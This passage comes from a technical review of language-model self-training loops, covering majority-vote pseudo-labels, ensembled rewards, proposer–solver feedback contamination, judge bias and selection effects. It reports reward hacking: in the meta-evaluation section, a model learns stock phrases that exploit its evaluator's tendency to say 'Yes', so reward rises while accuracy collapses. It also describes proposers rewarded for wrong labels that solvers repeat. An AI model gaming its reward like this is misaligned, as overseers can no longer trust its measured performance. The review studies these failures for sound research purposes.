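The filter removes questions with one or two matching answers, which Huang and colleagues expect to be ambiguous or badly labelled. It also removes questions with eight or more, because near-unanimous answers give GRPO little to learn from, even though their labels are probably the most reliable. Removing these questions also guards against a solver that answers every question with 0. Its answers would always match the majority, but the filter would leave it nothing to train on.

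### Gains, then decline

After three rounds, all four models that Huang and colleagues tested had improved on seven mathematics benchmarks and on three general reasoning benchmarks. The table gives average scores:

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
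| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 23.0 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, these figures imply gains of 7.4 and 4.8 points, but the paper's abstract reports 6.5 and 7.5. Some of the improvement did not depend on training the challenger. With questions from an untrained challenger, the 4B model reached 45.0 in mathematics and the 8B model reached 52.1.

Huang and colleagues also ran the 4B model without the filter. Its mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4, and its general score fell from 31.2 to 26.7. The second drop is about 4.5 points, although they report it as over 6 in the paper's text. Without the filter, the model kept most of its gain in mathematics but almost none in general reasoning.

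Every model size tested eventually got worse with more rounds. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round. The 4B model improved for three rounds, then fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth, still above its starting score.

Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. To measure this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 of the challenger's questions per round and treated its answers as correct. In a separate analysis they used Gemini:

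| Round | 4B labels correct, by GPT-4o | 4B labels correct, by Gemini | 0.6B labels correct, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 44.0% |

The two graders' estimates of label accuracy in the third round differ by 14 points, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep fall. Neither grader's answers are gold labels, because both graders can make the same mistakes as the solver. Part of the fall comes from harder questions. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. Voting still helped in the third round, when 63% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers, while the best solver got 50.5% right with single answers.

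Bad labels could explain the decline, but not its timing. In each round, label accuracy differed by less than four points between the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models, yet the smallest model peaked in the first round and the largest in the third. Huang and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the only cause and suggest that training on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies a model's biases. However, larger models may tolerate more noise, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

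Using one model for both roles gave worse results. The model's mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, while its label accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 33.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### One vote in detail

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times. Six attempts give the same wrong answer, three are correct, and one gives a different wrong answer. The question passes R-Zero's filter and earns the challenger a reward of 0.8.

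The hard vote used by R-Zero gives 1 to each answer in the majority and 0 to the rest. A softer alternative, the frequency reward, gives each answer the share of the ten answers that match it. The last two columns show the advantages that GRPO computes from these rewards:

| Answers | True reward | Hard vote | Frequency reward | Advantage, hard vote | Advantage, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
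| Six with the shared mistake | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| Three correct | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.22 | −0.89 |
| One with another mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.22 | −2.00 |

The mean reward error is the average distance between the reward and the true reward:

hard vote: (6 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.9

frequency reward: (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.58

The frequency reward has about a third less error than the hard vote, but it hardly changes what the solver learns from the shared mistake. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.18 for the frequency reward and 0.49 for the hard vote, so the mistake's advantage is almost the same under both. Both rewards train the solver towards the mistake and away from the correct answer.

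The frequency reward is less accurate than the hard vote when the majority is right. If the six matching answers were correct and the other four wrong, the hard vote would have no error and the frequency reward would have a mean error of 0.34. For votes that split this way, the hard vote therefore has the lower average error if the majority is right more than about 48% of the time.

### Measuring noise, coupling and skew

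Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that a reward set by a vote among the model's own answers differs from an ordinary noisy reward because its errors follow the model's confidence. The more often the model makes a particular mistake, the more likely the vote is to reward it. They define three measures.

Noise is the mean reward error computed above, 0.9 for the hard vote.

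Coupling compares the reward used in training with the reward the model would give its own answers by voting alone:

coupling = 1 − average |reward used − reward from the model's own vote|

When the loop trains on that vote directly, as R-Zero does, coupling is 1 whether the vote is right or wrong.

Skew shows whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly fail to reward correct ones:

skew = (total under-reward / total over-reward) − (share correct / share wrong)

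The subtracted term is the ratio that random errors would produce, so a negative skew means more over-reward than random errors would cause. In the example, the hard vote under-rewards three answers and over-rewards six, a ratio of 0.5. Random errors would give 3/7, or 0.43, so the skew is slightly positive. If we add a second question on which nine answers are correct and agree, the hard vote makes no new errors and the ratio stays at 0.5. But 12 of the 20 answers are now correct, so random errors would give 1.5 and the skew becomes −1. Voting makes few errors on questions the model answers well, so most of its errors are on questions the model usually gets wrong, where they tend to be over-rewards.

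To find out which of the three matters, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the correct rewards in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers lowered the final accuracy more than failing to reward correct ones. Rad and colleagues likewise found that false passes did more harm in their checker experiments. Yuan and colleagues explain that failing to reward a correct answer weakens the push in the right direction, while rewarding a wrong answer adds a push in another direction. Coupling strengthened the effect of the majority vote, which helped when the majority was right and did harm when it was wrong.

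When the same kind of model was then trained on rewards it computed itself, they became noisier over the run, and the errors shifted towards rewards that were too high.

### Voting across several models

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), pools the answers of several models before the vote. Suppose a second model answers the question above ten times, giving the shared mistake twice, the correct answer six times and other wrong answers twice. The mistake's average share across the two models is then 0.40 and the correct answer's is 0.45, so the correct answer wins. Coupling under a hard vote drops from 1 to 0.1 for the first model's answers. Pooling does not help if the second model tends to make the same mistake.

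RLER combines the two kinds of reward:

reward = α × hard vote + (1 − α) × frequency reward

Here α is the pooled confidence in the winning answer, which also depends on the probability the models assigned to the text of their own answers. When α is low, training uses fewer of the answers that won the vote, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. Each model trains on a different part of the questions so that the models don't become alike. At the end, Yuan and colleagues merge them into one.

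In the main experiment, they used two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight answers each, so RLER drew no more answers than the single-model methods did with 16. The table gives results over six mathematics benchmarks, first the average accuracy of one answer and then the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Reward | One answer | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
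| Model judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency reward | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Hard vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding (best earlier method) | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Verified answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER was 2.2 percentage points better than the best earlier self-rewarding method (6.2% in relative terms) and 1.4 points worse than training on verified answers (3.6% in relative terms). Removing the ensemble hurt accuracy more than removing any other component of the method.

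The frequency reward did much worse than the hard vote. Yuan and colleagues prove that the frequency reward has less error when the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer is the second most common. But this is only one of the cases that arise in training, and GRPO cancels much of the difference between the two rewards when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

After training with any of the self-rewarding methods in the table, the model also solved fewer problems within eight attempts than before, whereas rewards based on verified answers slightly raised that number. Voting is likely to have this effect because it penalizes a correct answer whenever a particular wrong answer is more common.

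### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, instead show an evaluator the question and a full solution, and ask it whether the answer is correct. The evaluator may be the model in training. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes":

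reward = ln P("Yes" | question, solution, "Is the answer correct?")

On GSM8K, this worked almost as well as training on true answers. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% accuracy to over 90%. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or stating that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to the model learning to trigger acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "Yes".

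Adding evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Averaging the rewards from the model itself and three other language models from different developers made the reward smoother, but the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

This does not necessarily conflict with the success of RLER's ensemble, because the two rewards can be exploited in different ways. An evaluator scores the whole solution, so a persuasive sentence can raise the score without changing the answer, whereas a vote rewards an answer only for matching other answers. The collapse also came late in unusually long training, so the comparison does not show that RLER would have avoided collapse in equally long runs.

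### Small amounts of ground truth

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the true answer on a small fraction of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable in long training when the evaluator saw the answer on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. Stopping early would also avoid the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires labelled problems too.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor what the evaluator treats as correct. The logarithm in the reward may be another reason why so few known answers are enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%. The reward rises by about 0.04. If the evaluator identifies the answer as wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01%, the reward is −9.2. Even if this happens on only 1% of prompts, it lowers the average reward by 0.092, more than twice what the phrase adds on the other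 99%. The size of the penalty matters because Rentschler and Roberts leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would shrink the penalty. With a reward limited to values between 0 and 1, the same 1% might protect less.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add known answers to R-Zero and call the result R-Few. They take a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, which is about 2,300 or 11,600 items. The challenger sees up to five of these questions as examples when it writes a new one, and the solver trains on them alongside the challenger's questions. The table shows average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks:

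| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The examples also kept the questions varied. Under R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions became extremely long. Yu and colleagues say R-Zero's later questions were harder mainly because they were longer. Under R-Few, both length and variety stayed stable.

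It is less clear how R-Few produced its gains. The known answers may have corrected the solver, or the examples may have improved the challenger's questions. Yu and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure in their ablations, but never either of these two uses of the data. They also did not compare R-Few with a model trained only on the 11,600 known items, and training on those items might account for much of the improvement.

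### Retraining a judge without using its own scores

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, keep a judge's mistakes out of its own training data by ranking answers according to how the models produced them. They add a judge to R-Zero's challenger and solver and retrain it each round on two kinds of pairs:

- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
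- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's answer in a single attempt.

Neither ranking depends on the judge's scores, so a judge that overrates some kind of answer can still receive pairs that contradict its scores. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero improved through at least ten rounds, while the methods they compared it with declined after two. J-Zero outperformed those methods by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on tasks without them.

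The rankings are right on average but will be wrong for some pairs, and the judge may learn unintended preferences from them. For example, assembled answers are probably longer than single-attempt ones, so the judge could learn to prefer length. Despite its name, J-Zero also uses some outside information, because its judge starts as an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

### Why pseudo-labels improved in EasyRL

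*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pseudo-labels became more accurate over the rounds. Its method, EasyRL, starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the labelled problems, then answers each unlabelled problem twice. If both answers agree, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model reviews the competing answers. The loop accepts the result only if the answers are not too scattered, and otherwise leaves the problem for a later round. In each round, the model trains on the new pseudo-labels together with the 2,000 known answers.

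Agreement and accuracy on the unlabelled problems rose over three rounds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks went from 38.5 before training to 45.3, 46.6 and 50.6 after successive rounds. Training on the labelled problems alone gave 43.3, and training with true answers to all 20,000 problems gave 49.5.

The last step, from 46.6 to 50.6, is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of the gain comes from two small tests, AIME24 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems), on which the model solved six more problems in total. The 1.5B model's scores rose more evenly, from 37.1 to 38.6 to 40.3.

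Several conditions differ from those in R-Zero:

| | R-Zero | EasyRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New ones each round, written by the challenger | 18,000 existing problems |
| Agreement required | 3 to 7 of 10 answers | Both of 2 answers, or limited scatter after a review |
| Known answers in training | None | 2,000 in every round |
| Label accuracy measured on | That round's new questions | The same problems every round |

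The last row explains part of the apparent conflict. EasyRL's accuracy rose on a fixed set of problems, while R-Zero's fell on questions that kept getting harder. R-Zero's solver also improved on fixed questions. Its accuracy rose from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds on the first round's questions, and from 44% to 50.5% on the third round's questions.

The selection rules also conflict. EasyRL prefers problems on which the model agrees with itself, which makes labels more accurate if the model is right more often than it repeats any one mistake. Suppose it gives the correct answer 60% of the time, one particular mistake 30% of the time, and scattered answers the rest of the time. Two answers are both correct with probability 0.36 and both that same mistake with probability 0.09, so about 80% of the agreed labels are correct. If the mistake is instead given 60% of the time and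 the correct answer 30%, only about 20% are. Training on known answers first makes it more common for the correct answer to outnumber any one mistake.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the 1.5B and 7B models. Omitting the initial training on labelled problems lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks by 2.0 and 3.5 points, respectively. Replacing the selected pseudo-labels with unsupervised reinforcement learning lowered it by 5.3 and 3.9 points. Selection therefore seems to matter at least as much as the early labels, although neither test removed the known answers from only the later rounds.

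EasyRL also draws on problems that people had already written and checked, so nearly all of them have a definite answer, while a challenger can write a question that has none. EasyRL's results cover only three rounds, and R-Zero's 4B model also improved for three rounds before declining in the fourth.

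## When proposer and scorer learn the same errors

A vote among one model's answers can confirm that model's own mistakes. In other loops, one model writes a question with an answer, and a second model attempts the question. The two may agree because they share a mistake, since the second model has usually trained on the first one's earlier answers, including the wrong ones. The result is feedback contamination, in which a model's own errors return to it as apparently independent evidence.

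### How a wrong answer returns as a reward

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, train a proposer and a solver that start from the same base model and can both search Wikipedia. The proposer reads a document, looks up related passages, and writes a question with an answer, which becomes the pseudo-label. The solver then attempts the question five times. If k attempts match the label, the proposer earns

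reward = (5 − k) / 4 when k is between 1 and 4, and 0 when k is 0 or 5

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The solver trains with GRPO and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label. The proposer thus earns most for questions that the solver rarely gets "right", and nothing for questions that seem impossible.

The zero for unmatched labels should also discourage wrong labels, because a solver that knows better won't match them. Yue and colleagues concede that this reduces wrong and ambiguous answers without eliminating them. It stops working once the solver has picked up the error. Suppose a document says that engineers finished a bridge in 1932 and opened it in 1934:

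1. The proposer asks when the bridge opened and gives 1932 as the answer.
2. One of the solver's attempts also says 1932. Training rewards it, and the solver becomes more likely to date the opening to 1932.
3. In the next round, the proposer uses the same document to ask who was mayor when the bridge opened. It again works from 1932.
4. Some of the solver's attempts start from 1932 too, so they match the label.
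5. The loop treats the question as hard but solvable and rewards the proposer for it.

If each attempt matches the label with probability m, independently of the others, the proposer's expected reward is

(5/4) × [(1 − m) − (1 − m)⁵]

The proposer's reward depends on m, the fraction of attempts in which the solver gives the label's answer. The reward is 0 when m is 0, rises to 0.39 when m is 0.1, peaks at 0.67 when m is about a third, and falls to 0.12 when m is 0.9. The proposer therefore gets about three times as much reward for a wrong label that the solver repeats in one attempt out of ten as for a correct label that it gives in nine out of ten.

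### An audit from outside the loop

In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by running Dr. Zero for three rounds with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. At each of 129 training steps, they saved the source documents, the labels and the solver's five answers to each question. After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document and judged the label and the solver's answers against it. These verdicts did not affect the questions, rewards or updates. GPT-6 Astra left a case unresolved if the document did not settle it, and its verdicts cover about 86% of the third round.

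Chen and colleagues track two quantities. False agreement is the share of label-answer pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. Lost credit is the share in which the solver is right but earns nothing because the label is wrong. The loop itself sees only how often answers match labels, and

agreement − solver accuracy = false agreement − lost credit

Ordinary label noise mostly causes lost credit, which makes the solver look worse than it is. This was the case in the first round, when false agreement, in which the solver's answer matches a wrong label, averaged only 0.4% for the 4B model and 0.3% for the 9B model. By the third round, false agreement had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit was only 2.0% and 2.5%. Agreement was then higher than the solver's true accuracy by 4.1 points for the 4B model (71.0% against 66.9%) and 6.3 points for the 9B model (75.2% against 68.9%). Chen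 and colleagues call this co-cheating, though they do not suggest that the models intend it.

About a quarter of the third-round labels were wrong at both model sizes. On those questions, the solver repeated the label's mistake in roughly 24% of its attempts with the 4B model and 33% with the 9B model, calculated by dividing false agreement by the share of wrong labels.

The problem was not visible in the benchmark scores. The average over seven question-answering benchmarks rose slightly in every round, from 38.4% before training to 40.0% for the 4B model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the 9B model. In the original Dr. Zero experiments, which used older Qwen2.5 models, the 7B model's average fell from 37.2% to 36.0% in the third round. Yue and colleagues describe this as a plateau and also report unstable training. They did not report an audit of the labels, so it is unclear whether shared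 errors contributed.

### Checking the label or changing the scorer

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, multi-sample verification, checks each label before training. The model being trained answers each new question three times with the source document and three times without it. The loop keeps the question only if at least two answers in each set agree and both sets have the same majority answer. That answer then replaces the proposer's label.

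The second, CrossFit, leaves the labels alone and changes which solver scores the proposer. Chen and colleagues divide the source documents into two halves and train an extra solver on the questions from each. From the second round on, each extra solver scores only questions from the half it did not train on. The main solver still trains on all the questions. The table shows third-round results, with the 4B model first and the 9B model second:

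| Training | False agreement | Labels correct | Benchmark average | GPU-hours reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% / 8.8% | 74.7% / 73.7% | 40.0% / 42.8% | 379 / 476 |
| Six-sample check | 5.7% / 7.2% | 74.7% / 77.0% | 40.7% / 43.6% | 719 / 903 |
| CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 81.9% / 85.1% | 48.8% / 51.2% | 650 / 854 |
| Both | 2.0% / 1.7% | 84.3% / 87.8% | 49.1% / 51.5% | 990 / 1,281 |

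The six-sample check nearly doubled the compute but achieved little. If each of the six answers were wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others, at most about 3% of the accepted labels would be wrong. Instead, 25% were wrong for the 4B model and 23% for the 9B model. The samples come from one model, so when one is wrong, the others usually make the same mistake.

CrossFit cut false agreement by more than half and raised the benchmark average by 8.8 and 8.4 points over Dr. Zero. The gains were larger on questions that require combining several facts (10.0 and 10.9 points) than on single-fact questions (7.3 and 5.2).

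These gains are surprisingly large. CrossFit improved on the untrained models by more than ten points, and Dr. Zero by less than two. Both used the same update rule for the main solver, so the whole difference must come from better questions and labels. Chen and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs of the full loop, so the size of the gain needs confirmation.

### Why a separate scorer is not enough

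CrossFit adds extra solvers and also keeps each one away from certain documents. To find out which change matters, Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions with their labels and had differently trained solvers answer them. The questions were the same in every condition, so differences in false agreement could only come from the solver:

| Solver that scores the saved questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
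|---|---|---|
| The loop's own solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solvers, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solvers, documents split | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver was no better than the original when it had learned from the same labels. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because two questions from one document can share the same misreading. In the bridge example, a solver that trained on the question about the opening date would also use 1932 when answering the question about the mayor.

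Splitting by document almost eliminated false agreement. The solver's accuracy on the saved questions also rose, from 68.7% to 77.0% for the 4B model and from 71.7% to 86.8% for the 9B model, so the solver was not merely disagreeing more often. False agreement was still only 0.5% and 0.2% with half as many updates, so extra training does not explain the result either. Halving the updates would also reduce the full loop's additional compute over Dr. Zero from 72–79% to 36–40%.

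The replay also weakens the explanation that both models misread difficult documents in the same way because they share a base model. The solvers that had not seen the documents came from the same base model, but they almost never repeated the wrong labels.

In the full loop, however, CrossFit left false agreement at 3.0% and 3.7%, far above the replay figures. The proposer may have learned to write questions that the new scorers mislabel in the same way, which could not happen in the replay because its questions were fixed. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that errors from pretraining, or from two documents that repeat the same false claim, can pass between the halves. A proposer that avoids hard questions could also lower false agreement without making the labels more reliable.

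The measurements also depend on a model, GPT-6 Astra. It comes from a different developer than the Qwen models and had the source document to check against, which makes shared mistakes less likely. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often human readers would agree with its verdicts, and the unresolved 14% may include the hardest cases.

### When the answer key contains the error

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) show that running code to obtain the answer helps with only some errors, even though a Python interpreter does not learn from anyone's labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "below n". The model then wrote short specifications, each with a program that implemented it, and the program's output became the answer key. Next, the model predicted the output from the specification alone, and the loop trained it on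 the predictions that matched the key.

On all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues checked, the program contained the misreading, so running it produced the wrong key. After three rounds, the model answered correctly in at most 3% of its attempts at test questions where the two readings differ. That figure reached 23% to 58% in four runs when a copy of the model from before fine-tuning wrote the programs.

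This is a best case, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that the earlier copy did not have the error. However, the copy did make other errors. On tasks about "the k-th smallest" number in a list, it sometimes counted from zero, as the fine-tuned model did, and so produced the wrong key for 5% to 34% of those tasks.

Running the code did correct errors about Python itself. In about 61% of its attempts, the untrained model answered as if Python always rounds halves away from zero, as in 54.5 to 55. Three rounds of training on executed answers reduced this to 4%. Running code shows how Python rounds but not what a specification was intended to mean, so the same scorer can be independent of the model for one error and not for another.

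Even a correct key cannot help if the filter excludes its task from training. The loop used only tasks on which between one and seven of eight attempts matched the key. The fine-tuned model counted from zero in nearly every attempt at a "k-th smallest" task, so it almost never matched a correct key. In one run, the key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed the filter in the first round. After six rounds, the model still made the mistake in 96% of its attempts.

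The successful correction also had a side effect. In the longest run, accuracy on the "at most" questions reached 88%, but when the limit itself was missing from the list, the model counted values above it in 46% of attempts, up from 7%. Almost every training task had the limit in the list, so the data could not distinguish the correct rule from "also count the nearest value above the limit". Chauhan and colleagues consider this one of several possible causes. A developer who tests only the cases where the old belief was wrong would miss the new error.

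### Judges that favour related models

When the scorer is a language-model judge, the error it shares with the proposer may be a preference for certain kinds of answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two small student models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

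Li and colleagues measure the percentage by which a student's win rate, when its own teacher is the judge, exceeds the average of its win rates under both teachers. If the student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and the excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. The leakage score is the average of this percentage over the two students.

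When GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect weakened with the distance between judge and data generator:

| Relation of judge to data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
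| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier identified the right teacher 82.4% of the time. Style caused part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

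Leakage was only 5.2% when Li and colleagues trained students with direct preference optimization. In that experiment, the related model ranked pairs of responses instead of writing responses for the student to imitate, so the lower leakage may reflect the kind of data more than the training method. A loop in which one model writes candidates, judges them and learns to imitate the winners is closer to the imitation case, where leakage was 23.6%.

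These are models from 2024, but newer work finds a similar bias even when the candidates have not trained on the judge's output. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No model judged its own answers. Each family's answers still got more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges, with an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, averaging 6.7.

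Measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family requires holding the candidates fixed. When each judge's support for its own family was simply compared with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the candidates held fixed, controlling for human ratings of the answers did not reduce the family advantage.

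Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges assigned higher probabilities to the text of those answers, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, training on a related judge's favourites would make the proposer's text even more familiar to that judge, and the bias could grow from round to round. Neither study ran a loop long enough to show whether this happens.

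Whether judges also favour their own answers depends heavily on the measure used. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares ten judges' scores for their own answers with their scores for others' answers. The raw differences run from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, and the apparent self-preference disappears under controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, finds self-preference in all its judges, but its measures also conflict. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

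Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error on hard questions. To exclude such error, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts only how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from a comparable model. In a self-training loop, a wrong answer that passes the judge enters the training data in either case, so the distinction matters for choosing a remedy but not for estimating the damage. Replacing the judge with a comparable model from another developer can help if the answer passed because of its style, but probably not if the question was too hard for the judge.

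### Whether calibrating the judge breaks the path

A judge that is too confident gives weak preferences too much influence. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, tested whether using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts limits the spread of its preferences. The agent in this experiment does not retrain its parameters. It keeps a weight for each of 11 prompting strategies and adjusts the weights after a judge compares a response with a baseline. In the standard version, a win multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. In the calibrated version, the judge gives a probability c that the response is better, and the weight changes by

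0.08 × (2c − 1)

so a judgment of 0.5 changes nothing. About 31% of the judgments lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

To measure what Liu calls coupling, the agent first adapts to text tasks and then to visual tasks described in words. Liu compares the final weights with those of an agent that saw only the visual tasks, then repeats the test in the opposite order. A coupling of 0 would mean that the first set of tasks left no trace:

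| Order of tasks | Standard | Calibrated | Reduction | Reduction against equal-sized wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then visual | 0.924 | 0.744 | 20% | 14% |
| Visual, then text | 1.580 | 0.806 | 49% | 21% |

The last column compares the calibrated version with a standard version in which wins and losses change the weights by the same proportion. In the text, Liu repeatedly gives the reduction as 23% to 31%, which matches neither these results nor the abstract. Liu also names two different pairs of models as agent and judge. Each condition had only five runs, and Liu reports no confidence intervals for coupling.

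The two versions also update the weights differently, which is a more basic problem. If the 11 strategies start with equal weights of about 0.09, a standard win adds 0.007. In the calibrated version, a judgment of 0.6 adds 0.016 and a fully confident one adds 0.08. The calibrated agent may have forgotten the first set of tasks faster, which would lower the coupling even if the judge's probabilities were no better than its verdicts. The experiment also had no gold labels, so it cannot show whether the probabilities were accurate or whether the agent chose better strategies.

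Even if the result is correct, most of the coupling remains. Liu suggests that the remaining coupling reflects preferences to which the judge assigns high confidence, and calibration alone cannot show whether those preferences are right.

Suppose a judge scores 100 candidates at 0.9, but only 60 are correct and the other 40 contain an error that the judge also makes. Calibrating against gold labels corrects the overconfidence by lowering the score to 0.6, so a filter that requires 0.8 will now reject all 100. But the candidates still have the same score, so no threshold can separate the 60 correct ones from the 40 incorrect ones. If the labels instead come from a model that makes the same error, they will mark all 100 candidates as correct, and calibration will raise the score to 1.

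Li and colleagues' tests of remedies support the same conclusion. Using comparisons labelled by humans, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student model than wrongly rejected it. This bias started at 17.8 points. Instructions in the prompt did not help, and a method called auto-calibration raised it to 20.7, but calibration with a separate held-out set lowered it to 7.3. Such a correction can change which candidate wins if it treats text from related models differently from other text, so it needs both outside data and a feature that identifies the affected candidates.

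When no such feature is known, the loop needs a scorer that makes different mistakes. Suppose a second scorer rejects 30 of the 40 wrong candidates and 3 of the 60 correct ones. Of the 67 that remain, 85% are correct. If the second scorer had learned from the same labels and rejected only 4 wrong candidates along with the same 3 correct ones, 93 would remain and 61% would be correct, hardly better than the original 60%.

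## Deciding what to keep with one reused evaluation set

A small selection set can mislead a loop even if the scorer grades every item correctly. When a loop edits an instruction or a program and keeps an edit if it scores better on the set, it tends to select edits that happen to suit those items. Its score on the set then rises faster than its accuracy on new items.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this decision and tests it in several hundred runs. In each round, the proposer writes K candidate changes, and each changed system answers the same n items as the incumbent, the version currently in use. A candidate's measured gain is its accuracy on these items minus the incumbent's. Greedy acceptance, the usual rule, adopts the candidate with the highest measured gain if that gain is above zero.

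Only items on which the two systems' scores differ affect the measured gain. In Hu and Tang's runs, the score difference on a single item had a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2. If the variance is 0.1, the standard error of the measured gain is 7.9 percentage points with 16 items (√(0.1/16)) and 2.0 points with 256.

### Two errors in one comparison

The model splits each measured gain into three parts:

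measured gain of candidate k = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is the true effect of candidate k, which varies between candidates with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error c is the same for all candidates in a round because all are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent scored above its true level on those items by chance, every candidate looks worse than it is. The error ηₖ is specific to candidate k. All three are independent and normally distributed, and c and ηₖ have standard deviations e_c and e_η.

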